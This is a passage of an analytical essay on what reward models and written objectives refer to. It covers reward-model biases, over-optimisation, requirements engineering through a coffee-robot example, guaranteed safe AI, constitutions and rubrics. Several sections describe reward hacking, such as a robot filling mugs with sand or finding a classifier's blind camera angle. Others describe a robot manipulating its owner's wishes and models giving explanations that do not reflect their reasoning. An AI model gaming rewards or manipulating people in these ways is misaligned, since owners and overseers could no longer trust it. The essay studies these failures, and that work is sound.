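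The same difference appeared in the base models before anyone had trained them on preferences. To measure it, Christian and colleagues used the fact that any two language models define an implicit reward, namely the one that would turn the first into the second through fine-tuning. Apart from a constant and a scale, it is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give an answer. Very rare strings can have enormous ratios, so the researchers weighted each one by its average probability:

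$$\frac{p + q}{2}\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

where $p$ is the first model's probability and $q$ the second's. An answer that rises from 10% to 40% gets 0.35. A piece of gibberish that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a much larger ratio but gets only about 0.000003. Going from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, "Freedom" came first among more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models that they tried.

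They also tested this measure on a model with a known bias, a Gemma model they had fine-tuned to favour ten words connected with authority. The weighted measure recovered those words better than the alternatives did.

In the study's most informative training runs, the researchers trained one reward model from Llama and another from Gemma, using the same 77,000 or so comparisons and the same settings. The gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With other data, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, but a reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, still differed from both after that many. A pair that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, but their method is designed to preserve some of the base model, which may explain it.

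The company could therefore ask the same raters the same questions and get different scores if it started from a different base model. The base models in these experiments date from 2024, and newer ones may have other biases, but the scores would still depend on the base model wherever developers build reward models this way.

This result bears on reference, but its implications depend on the theory of content. The preference for freedom over love existed before the raters made any choices, and training on those choices reduced it. If the score's content is what the raters' labels selected it to track, the remaining preference is an error that training failed to remove. If its content is whatever it carries information about, the score is partly about the probabilities the base model learned from its training text. The first account seems better, because the second would count every leftover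 bias as part of what the score correctly represents.

### Benchmarks and over-optimisation

Developers compare reward models with benchmarks such as RewardBench, the first public one, and its 2025 successor, RewardBench 2. The basic test is how often a model gives the higher score to the answer that the benchmark's makers marked as better. In the 2025 study, models ranked close together on RewardBench tended to rank words similarly. RewardBench position and base model together accounted for 80% of the variation in how closely the models' word rankings agreed.

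A benchmark score measures how well a model matches the benchmark's labels, so it can't show whether those labels stand for quality or approval. But a benchmark may also help determine what a reward model represents, because developers use benchmarks to decide which models to keep. Suppose the coffee company trains ten reward models and keeps the one that does best on questions whose answers a laboratory has checked. The company has then selected for quality, which the raters' labels alone did not do. This selection is weak, because choosing one model out of ten supplies at most 3.3 bits of information, whereas 50,000 comparisons can supply up to 50,000 bits.

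A reward model that ranks high on a benchmark can still become inaccurate when a chatbot learns to maximise its score. Researchers had already noticed that too much training against a reward model made a language model's output worse, and in 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. As they optimised harder against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Later researchers found the same pattern with human raters and attributed part of it to raters who disagreed with one another and with themselves.

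This work studies accuracy. Gao and his co-authors stipulated that the gold model was right, so they could say that the smaller model had gone wrong. With human raters, a fall in approval shows that the score no longer predicts approval, and an evaluator would need another standard to find out what had happened to quality.

### Separating quality from approval

The company could find out which of the three its reward model tracks by creating cases where they differ. First it would train the model on questions where the raters had looked up the facts, so that they always preferred the better answer. It would also vary the tone of the answers at random, so that confidence didn't predict which answer the raters preferred. The training data would then fit both quality and approval. Next it would test the model on questions where people commonly believe something false, such as the one about espresso.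 A language model has probably read enough to know both the truth and the popular mistake, so the reward model could use either.

| Change in the test | If the score tracks quality | If it tracks ordinary raters' approval | If it tracks confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the correct answer with the popular mistake, in the same tone | falls | rises | stays the same |
| Add a note that the rater has looked up the caffeine content | stays the same | rises for the correct answer | stays the same |
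| Rewrite the correct answer more confidently | stays the same | may rise | rises |

The second change is the most useful because it alters what the rater knows but not the answer. Such a note might not affect a reward model's score simply because the training data contained none, so some training questions should include notes about who the rater is.

The results would establish what the score tracks. According to teleosemantics, though, what the score represents also depends on the function it acquired in training. If the raters really had checked everything, their labels may have given the score the function of tracking quality. A model that then scored the popular mistake higher would be malfunctioning, whereas a model trained on ignorant raters would be working correctly when it gave the same score. The company would need to examine the training history as well as the test results to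 decide whether either score was a mistake.

Researchers could also test the network by changing its internal states. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite networks that learned to predict legal moves in board games and that encode the board position in a way that causally affects their predictions. Christian and colleagues wrote in 2026 that similar tools are still needed to explain how reward models inherit values. For the company's model, researchers could look for one internal state that varies with the actual caffeine content and another that varies with what the rater believes, then change each while holding the other fixed. If only the second affected the score, the score would depend on the rater's approval, even where the rater's belief usually matches the actual content.

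They should first try the method on models for which they already know the answer, as Christian and colleagues did with a Gemma model known to favor authority. They could train one reward model on laboratory measurements of caffeine and another on guesses by people who had never seen such measurements. If the method couldn't distinguish the two models, its result for the company's model would be very weak evidence.

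## How to write an objective whose terms are tied to the world

Someone has to write down what a reward model's score should stand for before a company can find out whether the model tracks caffeine content or the raters' approval. Software engineers have long faced a similar problem in requirements engineering, where they find out what customers want from a computer system and describe it precisely enough for programmers to build. Their methods separate the formal part of an objective from the parts that connect it to the world, so people can check each part on its own, but the methods don't explain how words refer to things.

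### Designations

In the 1990s, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed an influential approach to requirements that starts from the environment, the part of the world that a machine will affect. Zave says the environment is the only thing that matters in requirements. Someone who buys a lift control system cares where the lift stops, and the bits in the computer's memory matter only because they help to move it.

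*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo. A visitor puts a coin in the slot and pushes the barrier partway, and the barrier then turns by itself and lets the visitor in. A computer locks and unlocks the barrier. Before writing any formulas, Jackson and Zave write designations, each of which pairs a formal term with an informal description that lets people recognise what the term names. For example, $\text{Push}(e)$ means that in event $e$ a visitor pushes the barrier to its intermediate position.

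Only five of their terms are specific to the turnstile, but the list defines what the requirement is about. Without it, the developers might think their job was to control a turnstile, admit visitors, or make the zoo profitable. If they thought it was to make the zoo profitable, they might recommend selling the land. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering*, a 2025 survey of the field, still cites Zave and Jackson on the danger of vague terms.

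Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, advises engineers to designate as few terms as possible and to choose ones that people can recognise reliably. "Male", "female" and "parent" are enough to define "uncle", "niece" and every other biological relationship. "Flight" is a bad choice for an airline's software, although everyone uses the word, because people may disagree about whether a cancelled flight is a flight. "Coffee" is probably better than "flight" and worse than "push", because people can nearly always recognise coffee but may disagree about a drink made from roasted barley.

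### Specification, assumptions and requirement

Jackson and Zave distinguish three kinds of statement. A requirement, $R$, describes what the customer wants to be true of the environment. The environment assertions, $E$, often called domain assumptions, describe what is true of it whatever the machine does. A specification, $S$, describes how the machine should behave where it meets the environment. The engineers have finished their job when

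$$E, S \vdash R$$

which means that $R$ follows logically from $E$ and $S$, with no further knowledge of the environment.

At the zoo, the requirement is that entries never outnumber coins, but the computer can't detect an entry. It can detect coins and pushes. The mechanism makes pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so there are never more entries than pushes. Visitors also can't push a locked barrier. The specification therefore has the computer lock the barrier whenever the number of pushes has caught up with the number of coins, which gives

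$$\text{entries} \le \text{pushes} \le \text{coins}$$

The mechanism guarantees the first inequality, and the computer guarantees the second. At least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push, so the computer must lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds. If the part that slows the barrier wore out and the first delay fell to 500 milliseconds, a computer that took 700 milliseconds to lock it could let someone in free, although the software would still meet its specification.

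A programmer must be able to implement a specification without knowing about the domain where the machine will be used. The specification can refer only to events and states that the machine shares with its environment, constrain only those that the machine controls, and depend only on what has already happened.

### The coffee objective

The engineer can write the coffee robot's objective in the same way. She needs four terms:

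| Term | How to recognise it | Can the robot detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{Deliver}(e, m)$ | In event $e$, the robot sets mug $m$ down on the owner's table | Yes, and the robot controls it |
| $\text{Reads}(m)$ | The tray sensor outputs 1 while mug $m$ is on the tray | Yes |
| $\text{Full}(m)$ | The contents of mug $m$ come within two centimetres of the rim | No |
| $\text{Coffee}(m)$ | Mug $m$ holds a drink made by passing hot water through ground, roasted coffee beans | No |

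The requirement is that the robot delivers only coffee. If we leave out the times at which things happen, the statements are:

- Requirement $R$: for every $e$ and $m$, if $\text{Deliver}(e, m)$, then $\text{Coffee}(m)$.
- Specification $S$: for every $e$ and $m$, if $\text{Deliver}(e, m)$, then $\text{Reads}(m)$.
- Assumption $E_1$: for every $m$, if $\text{Reads}(m)$, then $\text{Full}(m)$. The sensor outputs 1 only for full mugs.
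- Assumption $E_2$: for every $m$, if $\text{Full}(m)$, then $\text{Coffee}(m)$. Every full mug in the house holds coffee.

The requirement follows because the robot delivers a mug only if the sensor outputs 1 for it, the sensor outputs 1 only if the mug is full, and a full mug holds coffee.

When the child fills a mug with sand, $E_2$ is false. The robot has met its specification, the sensor has worked properly, and the logic is valid, but the owner gets sand. In the section on whether a reward can be wrong, people could disagree about what had gone wrong in this case, but here the engineer can point to $E_2$ as the false statement.

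A robot that never moved would also satisfy $R$, so she needs a second requirement, that the owner gets coffee soon after asking for it. This requirement depends on another assumption, that someone always keeps a full mug of coffee within the robot's reach. The zoo also has a second requirement, that visitors who have paid can get in.

If mugs of sand became common, better software wouldn't help, because the sensor gives the same output for sand and coffee. The engineer would have to buy a sensor that responds to something only coffee has. Jackson describes a similar case, in which a lift customer wants the lift to forget a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. No program can do this with ordinary lift equipment, which can't tell passengers apart, so the customer would have to change the equipment.

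She could also follow Bridgman and define $\text{Coffee}(m)$ as $\text{Reads}(m)$. The requirement would then follow from the specification alone. Jackson and Zave distinguish definitions, which observation can't refute, from assertions, which it can. For example, their assertion that pushes and entries alternate would be false if someone saw two pushes with no entry between them. The coffee objective is tied to the world because $\text{Coffee}(m)$ has its own designation, so someone can taste a drink and find that $E_2$ is false.

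A designation is for people and doesn't give the robot a concept of coffee. It uses words such as "beans" and "hot water" that already refer to things. This is the local descriptivism that Lewis accepted.

### Assumptions that the machine can break

The zoo's computer isn't rewarded for damaging the turnstile, but a learning robot might be rewarded for making its engineer's assumptions false. Suppose the engineer turns the specification into a reward of 1 each time the robot delivers a mug with a sensor reading of 1. If sand is closer than the coffee machine, the robot may learn to fill mugs with sand. Training would then have made $E_2$ false, even if it had been true in that house for years.

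The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based on Zave and Jackson's later definitions, describes domain assumptions as true "without or in spite of the machine". Jackson adds that they should describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and warns that traffic patterns and people's habits are hard to predict after a new system arrives. An optimising machine makes this much harder, because the engineer has to find assumptions that will stay true while the machine searches for reward. She might rely on a chemical sensor in a sealed unit, but this assumes that the robot can't open the unit or get a high reading from something other than coffee.

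### What a correctness proof leaves out

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up its own signals reflected off the rising moon. Smith (1985) opens *The Limits of Correctness* with this case and concludes that proving the program correct would probably not have prevented the alarm.

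A proof of correctness establishes that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. Programmers write both in terms of a model, a simplified description of the situation. The model of the sky at the station didn't include radar reflections from the moon, so a specification based on it would not have mentioned them. Smith therefore thinks "correctness" is a misleading word and proposes "relative consistency" instead. According to the blogger egdaylight, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has since made the same point about formal verification.

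The specification may also fail to express what its author wants. Smith imagines a program that takes a number $C$ and must find $A$ and $B$ such that $A \times B = C$. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the author forbids 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

The derivation for the coffee robot has the same limit. Its three steps would still be valid if $\text{Coffee}(m)$ stood for sand, because validity depends only on the form of the statements, which Putnam's shuffle preserves. The proof doesn't show that the designations are correct or that $E_1$ and $E_2$ are true. Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of the relation between a model and the world, and he wasn't sure that such a theory could be formal.

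Smith also doubts that anyone can list all the assumptions. Someone who orders a refrigerator might specify its temperature, volume and power consumption without adding that it shouldn't throw objects across the room. A customer who puts a running toaster inside it could complain that it doesn't stay at the specified temperature. Still, he thinks attempting a proof is useful because it forces people to make their model explicit, and they find many mistakes in the process.

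Evidence about the world has to come from acting in it. A robot that reaches for a wheel finds out whether its model of the wheel's position was accurate. A simulation can't provide this evidence because it is built from the model. If the coffee robot's owner tastes 300 deliveries and they are all coffee, he can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. But this bound applies only to conditions like those of the 300 deliveries. An early-warning station that mistakes the moon for missiles could pass a similar test on nights when the moon was below the horizon.

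### Labelling functions

Machine learning systems have assumptions of this kind too, although their designers don't always write them down. A reward machine, the kind of automaton described at the start, needs something outside it to decide when "owner has coffee" is true, which researchers call the labelling function. It takes what the robot observes, $o$, and returns a set of propositions, $L(o)$. The domain assumption is then

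$$\text{"owner has coffee"} \in L(o) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the owner has coffee}$$

The engineer can inspect the automaton and prove things about it, but this assumption concerns a camera, a classifier and a kitchen.

Even an accurate labelling function can be unreliable when an automaton uses it. Suppose the classifier mistakes cola for coffee in 10% of images, and the automaton gives the reward the first time the label appears. If the mistakes are independent, a robot that shows the classifier the same glass of cola ten times gets the reward with probability $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$, but a robot that learns which camera angle causes the mistake gets the reward every time. The engineer could make independent mistakes less likely to trigger the reward by having the automaton require the label in several images in a row, but this wouldn't help against a robot that had found the angle.

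### Construct validity

Some requirements mention things that nobody can observe directly. Suppose the engineer wants the owner to be satisfied and measures this by whether the owner finishes his drink. Social scientists call an unobservable quality like satisfaction a construct, and a measurement has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. In 2021 Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this idea to computer systems that measure qualities such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of committing another crime.

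One example is a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted patients' future costs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. It predicted costs well, but its design relied on the false assumption that costs measure need.

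Jacobs and Wallach recommend several tests. For the finished drinks, the engineer should ask whether the measure:

- covers everything that matters about satisfaction, including the taste and the temperature;
- agrees with other measures, such as what the owner says when a friend asks him;
- stays independent of things it isn't supposed to measure, such as how thirsty he is;
- predicts what satisfaction should predict, such as his asking for another cup tomorrow;
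- has acceptable consequences when people use it.

The last test is especially important for a reward. A robot rewarded for finished drinks could serve very small ones, even if finishing a drink was excellent evidence of satisfaction before it was rewarded.

These tests can show that a measure is bad, but not which construct it should measure. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) takes an example from work on bias in language software. Researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to decide which associations were harmful stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning. Their choice seems reasonable, but they couldn't have made it by measuring the associations alone.

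### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a similar structure for advanced AI, which they called guaranteed safe AI. In it, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. In Jackson's terms, the world model corresponds to $E$, and the safety specification, despite its name, is a requirement. That year, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding a programme along these lines.

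The proposal makes its assumptions explicit, which is an advantage over training a system and hoping it behaves well. But as Großmann objects, the guarantee depends on the specification and the world model, and an accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open environment. He imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. The work looks harmless, but a pathogen that relies on a similar interaction may appear later, and no world model could have included it before it existed.

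A small error in the model can also weaken a guarantee considerably. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm in the model is at most $\delta$. Suppose also that, in every situation the system reaches, the model's probability for any event in the next step is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. Then over $T$ steps

$$P(\text{harm in the world}) \le \delta + T\varepsilon$$

With $\delta = 0.001$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and 1,000 steps, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. The verifier can prove $\delta$, but only observation can support a value for $\varepsilon$, and the system may reach situations nobody has observed.

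Requirements with no time limit are even more fragile. Suppose the model gives a zero probability of spilling coffee on any trip, but the true probability is one in a million. The model then implies that the robot will never spill, but a robot that runs forever is certain to. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, cites a proof by Rajeev Alur and colleagues that, for some such goals, a tiny change in these probabilities can completely change which behaviour is best.

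Großmann also collects results about how hard verification is. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the networks grow. Transformers, the design behind most language models, can be even harder to verify. A 2026 result by Pascal Bergsträßer and others shows that checking simple properties of one restricted kind of transformer can require memory that grows exponentially. These are worst-case results, and Großmann accepts that restricted systems may be easier to check.

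Supporters could reply that they don't need a model of everything. An engineer can limit a system to a few actions, keep several world models and require the system to be safe under all of them, and switch to a simpler controller when observations contradict the models. This seems promising for a robot in one kitchen or for a power grid. It is much less clear how it would work for a system that advises millions of people, because the specification would need terms such as "harm" and the world model would have to include how people respond to the advice.

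### Objectives in ordinary language

The engineer could instead tell the robot in English to bring the owner coffee when he asks for it. mlogan thought this was circular because the machine would have to turn the request into a formal utility function. Modern language models make that premise doubtful, since they often do what people ask without anyone having written such a function for each request.

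Developers now write long documents of this kind for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. In the version of the constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic explains that it uses words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they normally mean. It is relying on the borrowed reference discussed in the last section, and English speakers can go on correcting one another's use of the words. A customer can compare the document with what a model did and argue that the model broke a rule, which they couldn't do with a list of weights.

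But something has to apply written principles to cases. In Constitutional AI, the training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to such principles, and developers then train it on the results. The principles affect the finished model only through these judgments. Spizzirri objects that the model learns which revisions count as compliant, not what the constitution means. This is probably too strong, because understanding a word may involve little more than applying it well in enough new cases. He is more convincing when he points out that the rules to be helpful and to be harmless conflict whenever a helpful answer would be dangerous, and that neither includes a way to resolve the conflict.

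Judges have the same difficulty with statutes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares judges with AI systems. A judge starts from written rules, looks at how earlier courts applied them, and extends the pattern to the new case. A language model extends patterns in its training data, which serves as precedent. In both cases, more than one extension may fit the earlier examples.

Caputo cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's discussion of *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, an English case about a mother who suffered severe shock when she saw her injured family in hospital after a road accident. Earlier courts had compensated people who saw an accident or came upon the scene soon afterwards. Their decisions fitted two rules, one covering only shock at or near the scene and the other covering any shock a careless driver should have foreseen. This is like plus and quus, except that both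 rules are sensible. Dworkin thought a judge should choose the interpretation that fits the past decisions and puts them in the best moral light. Similarly, where the constitution is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to use the interpretation that makes the document most coherent.

Caputo also quotes H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, on why it is hard to write rules for the future. Hart gave two reasons, our "relative ignorance of fact" and our "relative indeterminacy of aim". The engineer has both problems. She didn't know about the sand, so one of her assumptions was false. And when she wrote "coffee", she hadn't decided whether roasted barley counted, so her requirement was incomplete. Learning more facts would help with the first problem but might not with the second.

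The comparison with judges is less convincing about what constrains the interpreter. A precedent can bind a judge who disagrees with it, because she recognises the earlier court's authority. Training data changes what a model tends to do, whether or not the model treats any of it as an authority. Judges also publish their reasons, and higher courts can overrule them. A developer could adopt part of this system by publishing difficult cases and explaining how they were decided. Caputo favours combining rules with cases.

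### Rubrics as rewards

For training, developers often divide an instruction into a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. Suppose the coffee company uses a rubric for the question about caffeine, and a chatbot wrongly names the espresso:

| Criterion | Weight | Credit from an accurate judge | Credit from a judge that shares the popular mistake |
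|---|---|---|---|
| Names the drink with more caffeine | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives the size of each drink | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The first criterion is about caffeine no matter which model applies it, so a laboratory test can show that the second judge is wrong. That is better than a single score such as 0.85, which might stand for quality, approval or tone. But training uses only the judge's number, so the chatbot still learns from the mistake.

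Jackson's advice about choosing terms applies here. "Gives the size of each drink" is like "push", since people and models will nearly always agree on whether an answer does it. "Is helpful" is more like "flight". A company that wants reliable rewards will be tempted to use only criteria like the first, but it then has to assume that any answer that meets them all is good. A model may learn to satisfy the criteria without doing what they were meant to measure, as with the tests that programmers use to reward code.

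### Pointing to a person

An engineer who can't write down what the owner wants might write an objective that refers to him. In 2012 Paul Christiano, who later worked on eliciting latent knowledge, proposed a formal version of this idea, which philosophers and AI researchers call indirect normativity. It has three steps:

1. Collect detailed data about a person's brain or behaviour, and use it to define a mathematical model of how he would respond to any input.
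2. Define a simple imaginary environment in which this simulated person has a very powerful computer and as much time as he needs.
3. Let the utility function be whatever he writes down at the end.

The definition specifies a utility function without anyone having to run the simulation. A machine would try to work out what that function is and act on its best guess. The simulated person could think about carbon-14, chimpanzees and roasted barley, so the engineer wouldn't need to foresee the problems of utility rebinding.

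This leaves fewer things that need a connection to the world, but it doesn't eliminate them. The first step still has to identify a person and extend a finite record of him to situations he has never been in. Many programs fit any finite record, just as many functions fit a finite list of sums. Christiano chose among them by preferring simple ones, but he later argued that some of the simplest might contain simulated beings who would deliberately choose the program's outputs to influence whoever relied on it.

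Tamsin Leake, an independent alignment researcher, later proposed pointing to a computer file. In her scheme, a person receives a file of random bits as a question and later writes another file as an answer. The objective refers to what the answer would have been if the question had been different. A long random file is easier to identify than coffee, since the chance that another file has the same 1,000 bits by accident is $2^{-1000}$. But a world model made of atoms or quantum fields doesn't contain files, so the machine needs a rule for reading bits from physical states. An arbitrarily complicated rule can find any string of bits almost anywhere. The proposal therefore has to favour simple rules, as Lewis had to favour natural properties to rule out Putnam's shuffle.

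Even a perfect pointer to the owner doesn't determine which facts about him the objective should depend on. Großmann repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. When the owner orders coffee at 11 at night, his instruction is to bring coffee, but sleeping is in his interest.

The engineer might settle this by pointing to his considered judgment, but she would have to say what kind of consideration she means. Spizzirri raises this objection to the constructivist view that moral truths are the results of a rational procedure. A designer who encodes the procedure instead of its results has to choose among the incompatible procedures that philosophers have described, and she can't make that choice from data about people's behaviour. Großmann similarly objects to the proposal that AI systems should follow principles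 that come from a fair process, because someone then has to define a fair process.

A designation should also let people tell when the thing it describes is present. People can recognize the owner, but they can't observe what he would say after a thousand years of thought, because he won't live that long. The engineer could ask him to think for a week, then compare his answer with the machine's prediction. This would give some evidence of whether the machine can predict the thousand-year answer, though a week is a far shorter time.

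Christiano's later work replaced the single imagined reflection with steps that people could carry out. In iterated amplification, people work with AI assistants to answer questions that are too hard for either alone, and developers use the answers to train better assistants. These people exist, and others can check at least some of their answers. Spizzirri calls this an important advance but objects that each round's approval becomes a fixed target for the next. This objection would apply even if every pointer worked perfectly.

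### Fixed and revisable objectives

Spizzirri argues more broadly that no fixed specification of values can keep a very capable system reliably aligned. He combines three claims: facts about what people choose don't determine what anyone ought to choose; values such as liberty and mercy have no common scale, so no utility function can represent them completely; and an AI system changes the world in ways that change what the words in its objective mean.

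His example of the third claim is a system trained to be transparent, which at the time means giving clear explanations. Later systems learn to give clear explanations that don't reflect how they reached their answers. "Transparent" could then mean either clear or faithful, and the original specification doesn't determine which, because nobody had needed the distinction.

Spizzirri attributes the problem to what he calls closure, and distinguishes four kinds by what stops changing: the system's parameters, its objective, the human oversight of it, or the concepts it uses to interpret values. He counts a system as closed if its objective and its concepts are both fixed. A coffee robot that updates its network every night is still closed if it always updates towards the same reward. A robot whose engineer writes a new reward function every month is also closed, because it optimises a fixed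 function in between. He wants systems whose values develop continuously through contact with people and with the consequences of the systems' own actions.

He identifies a real weakness, but offers little evidence for his alternative. He cites findings that models given tools and more independence misbehave more than they do in ordinary tests. He would expect this of closed systems, but the experiments included no open system for comparison. He acknowledges that he cannot yet test whether a system responds to moral reasons or only imitates the response, and he leaves the design of an open system to later papers.

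Fixed objectives also have advantages. Großmann, who doubts that alignment can be solved at all, argues that people can test whether a system is aligned only if they choose the target beforehand. Otherwise they can call any bad result unintended. He compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what someone could have known at the time. If an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000, its designers might reasonably have called it aligned, and it would be odd to withdraw that judgment because transformers later caused harm.

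A fixed objective is also harder to manipulate. Suppose the robot's objective is to make whatever its owner currently wants to drink. Hot water is easier to make than coffee, so the robot has a reason to persuade him that he prefers hot water. If it succeeds, it has met its objective, and a record of his current wishes would show no problem. Under an objective that refers to what he wanted when he bought the robot, this would be a failure. Großmann calls such a change in people's values performative target shift. It can happen without any plan to manipulate, as people get used to what a system gives them. Spizzirri accepts that an open system's values might be manipulated and would be at least as hard to verify as a closed system's.

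But under the fixed objective, the robot would also fail if the owner gave up coffee on his doctor's advice and it brought him water. The two cases differ in what caused the owner to change his mind, so an objective based only on what he wanted originally or what he wants now can't distinguish them.

Jackson and Zave's three kinds of statement suggest a compromise, because each should change for a different reason. The engineer should correct a domain assumption as soon as someone finds a mug of sand, whatever the owner wants. She should add to a designation when it leaves a case unclear, such as roasted barley. She should change the requirement only when the owner changes his mind, preferably after talking to someone other than the robot. Between revisions, everyone can check the robot against a fixed text, and the robot gains nothing under that text by changing what the owner wants.

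Spizzirri would count this as a series of closures, and he may be right that it isn't enough for a system that changes its surroundings faster than people can revise the text. But he accepts closed specifications for tools that do a limited job under outside supervision, and he admits that whatever people use to monitor an open system is also a specification that could become closed. A robot that only carries mugs around one house is a tool in his sense. A robot that plans its owner's whole evening and influences what the owner wants from it is closer to the systems that worry Spizzirri.
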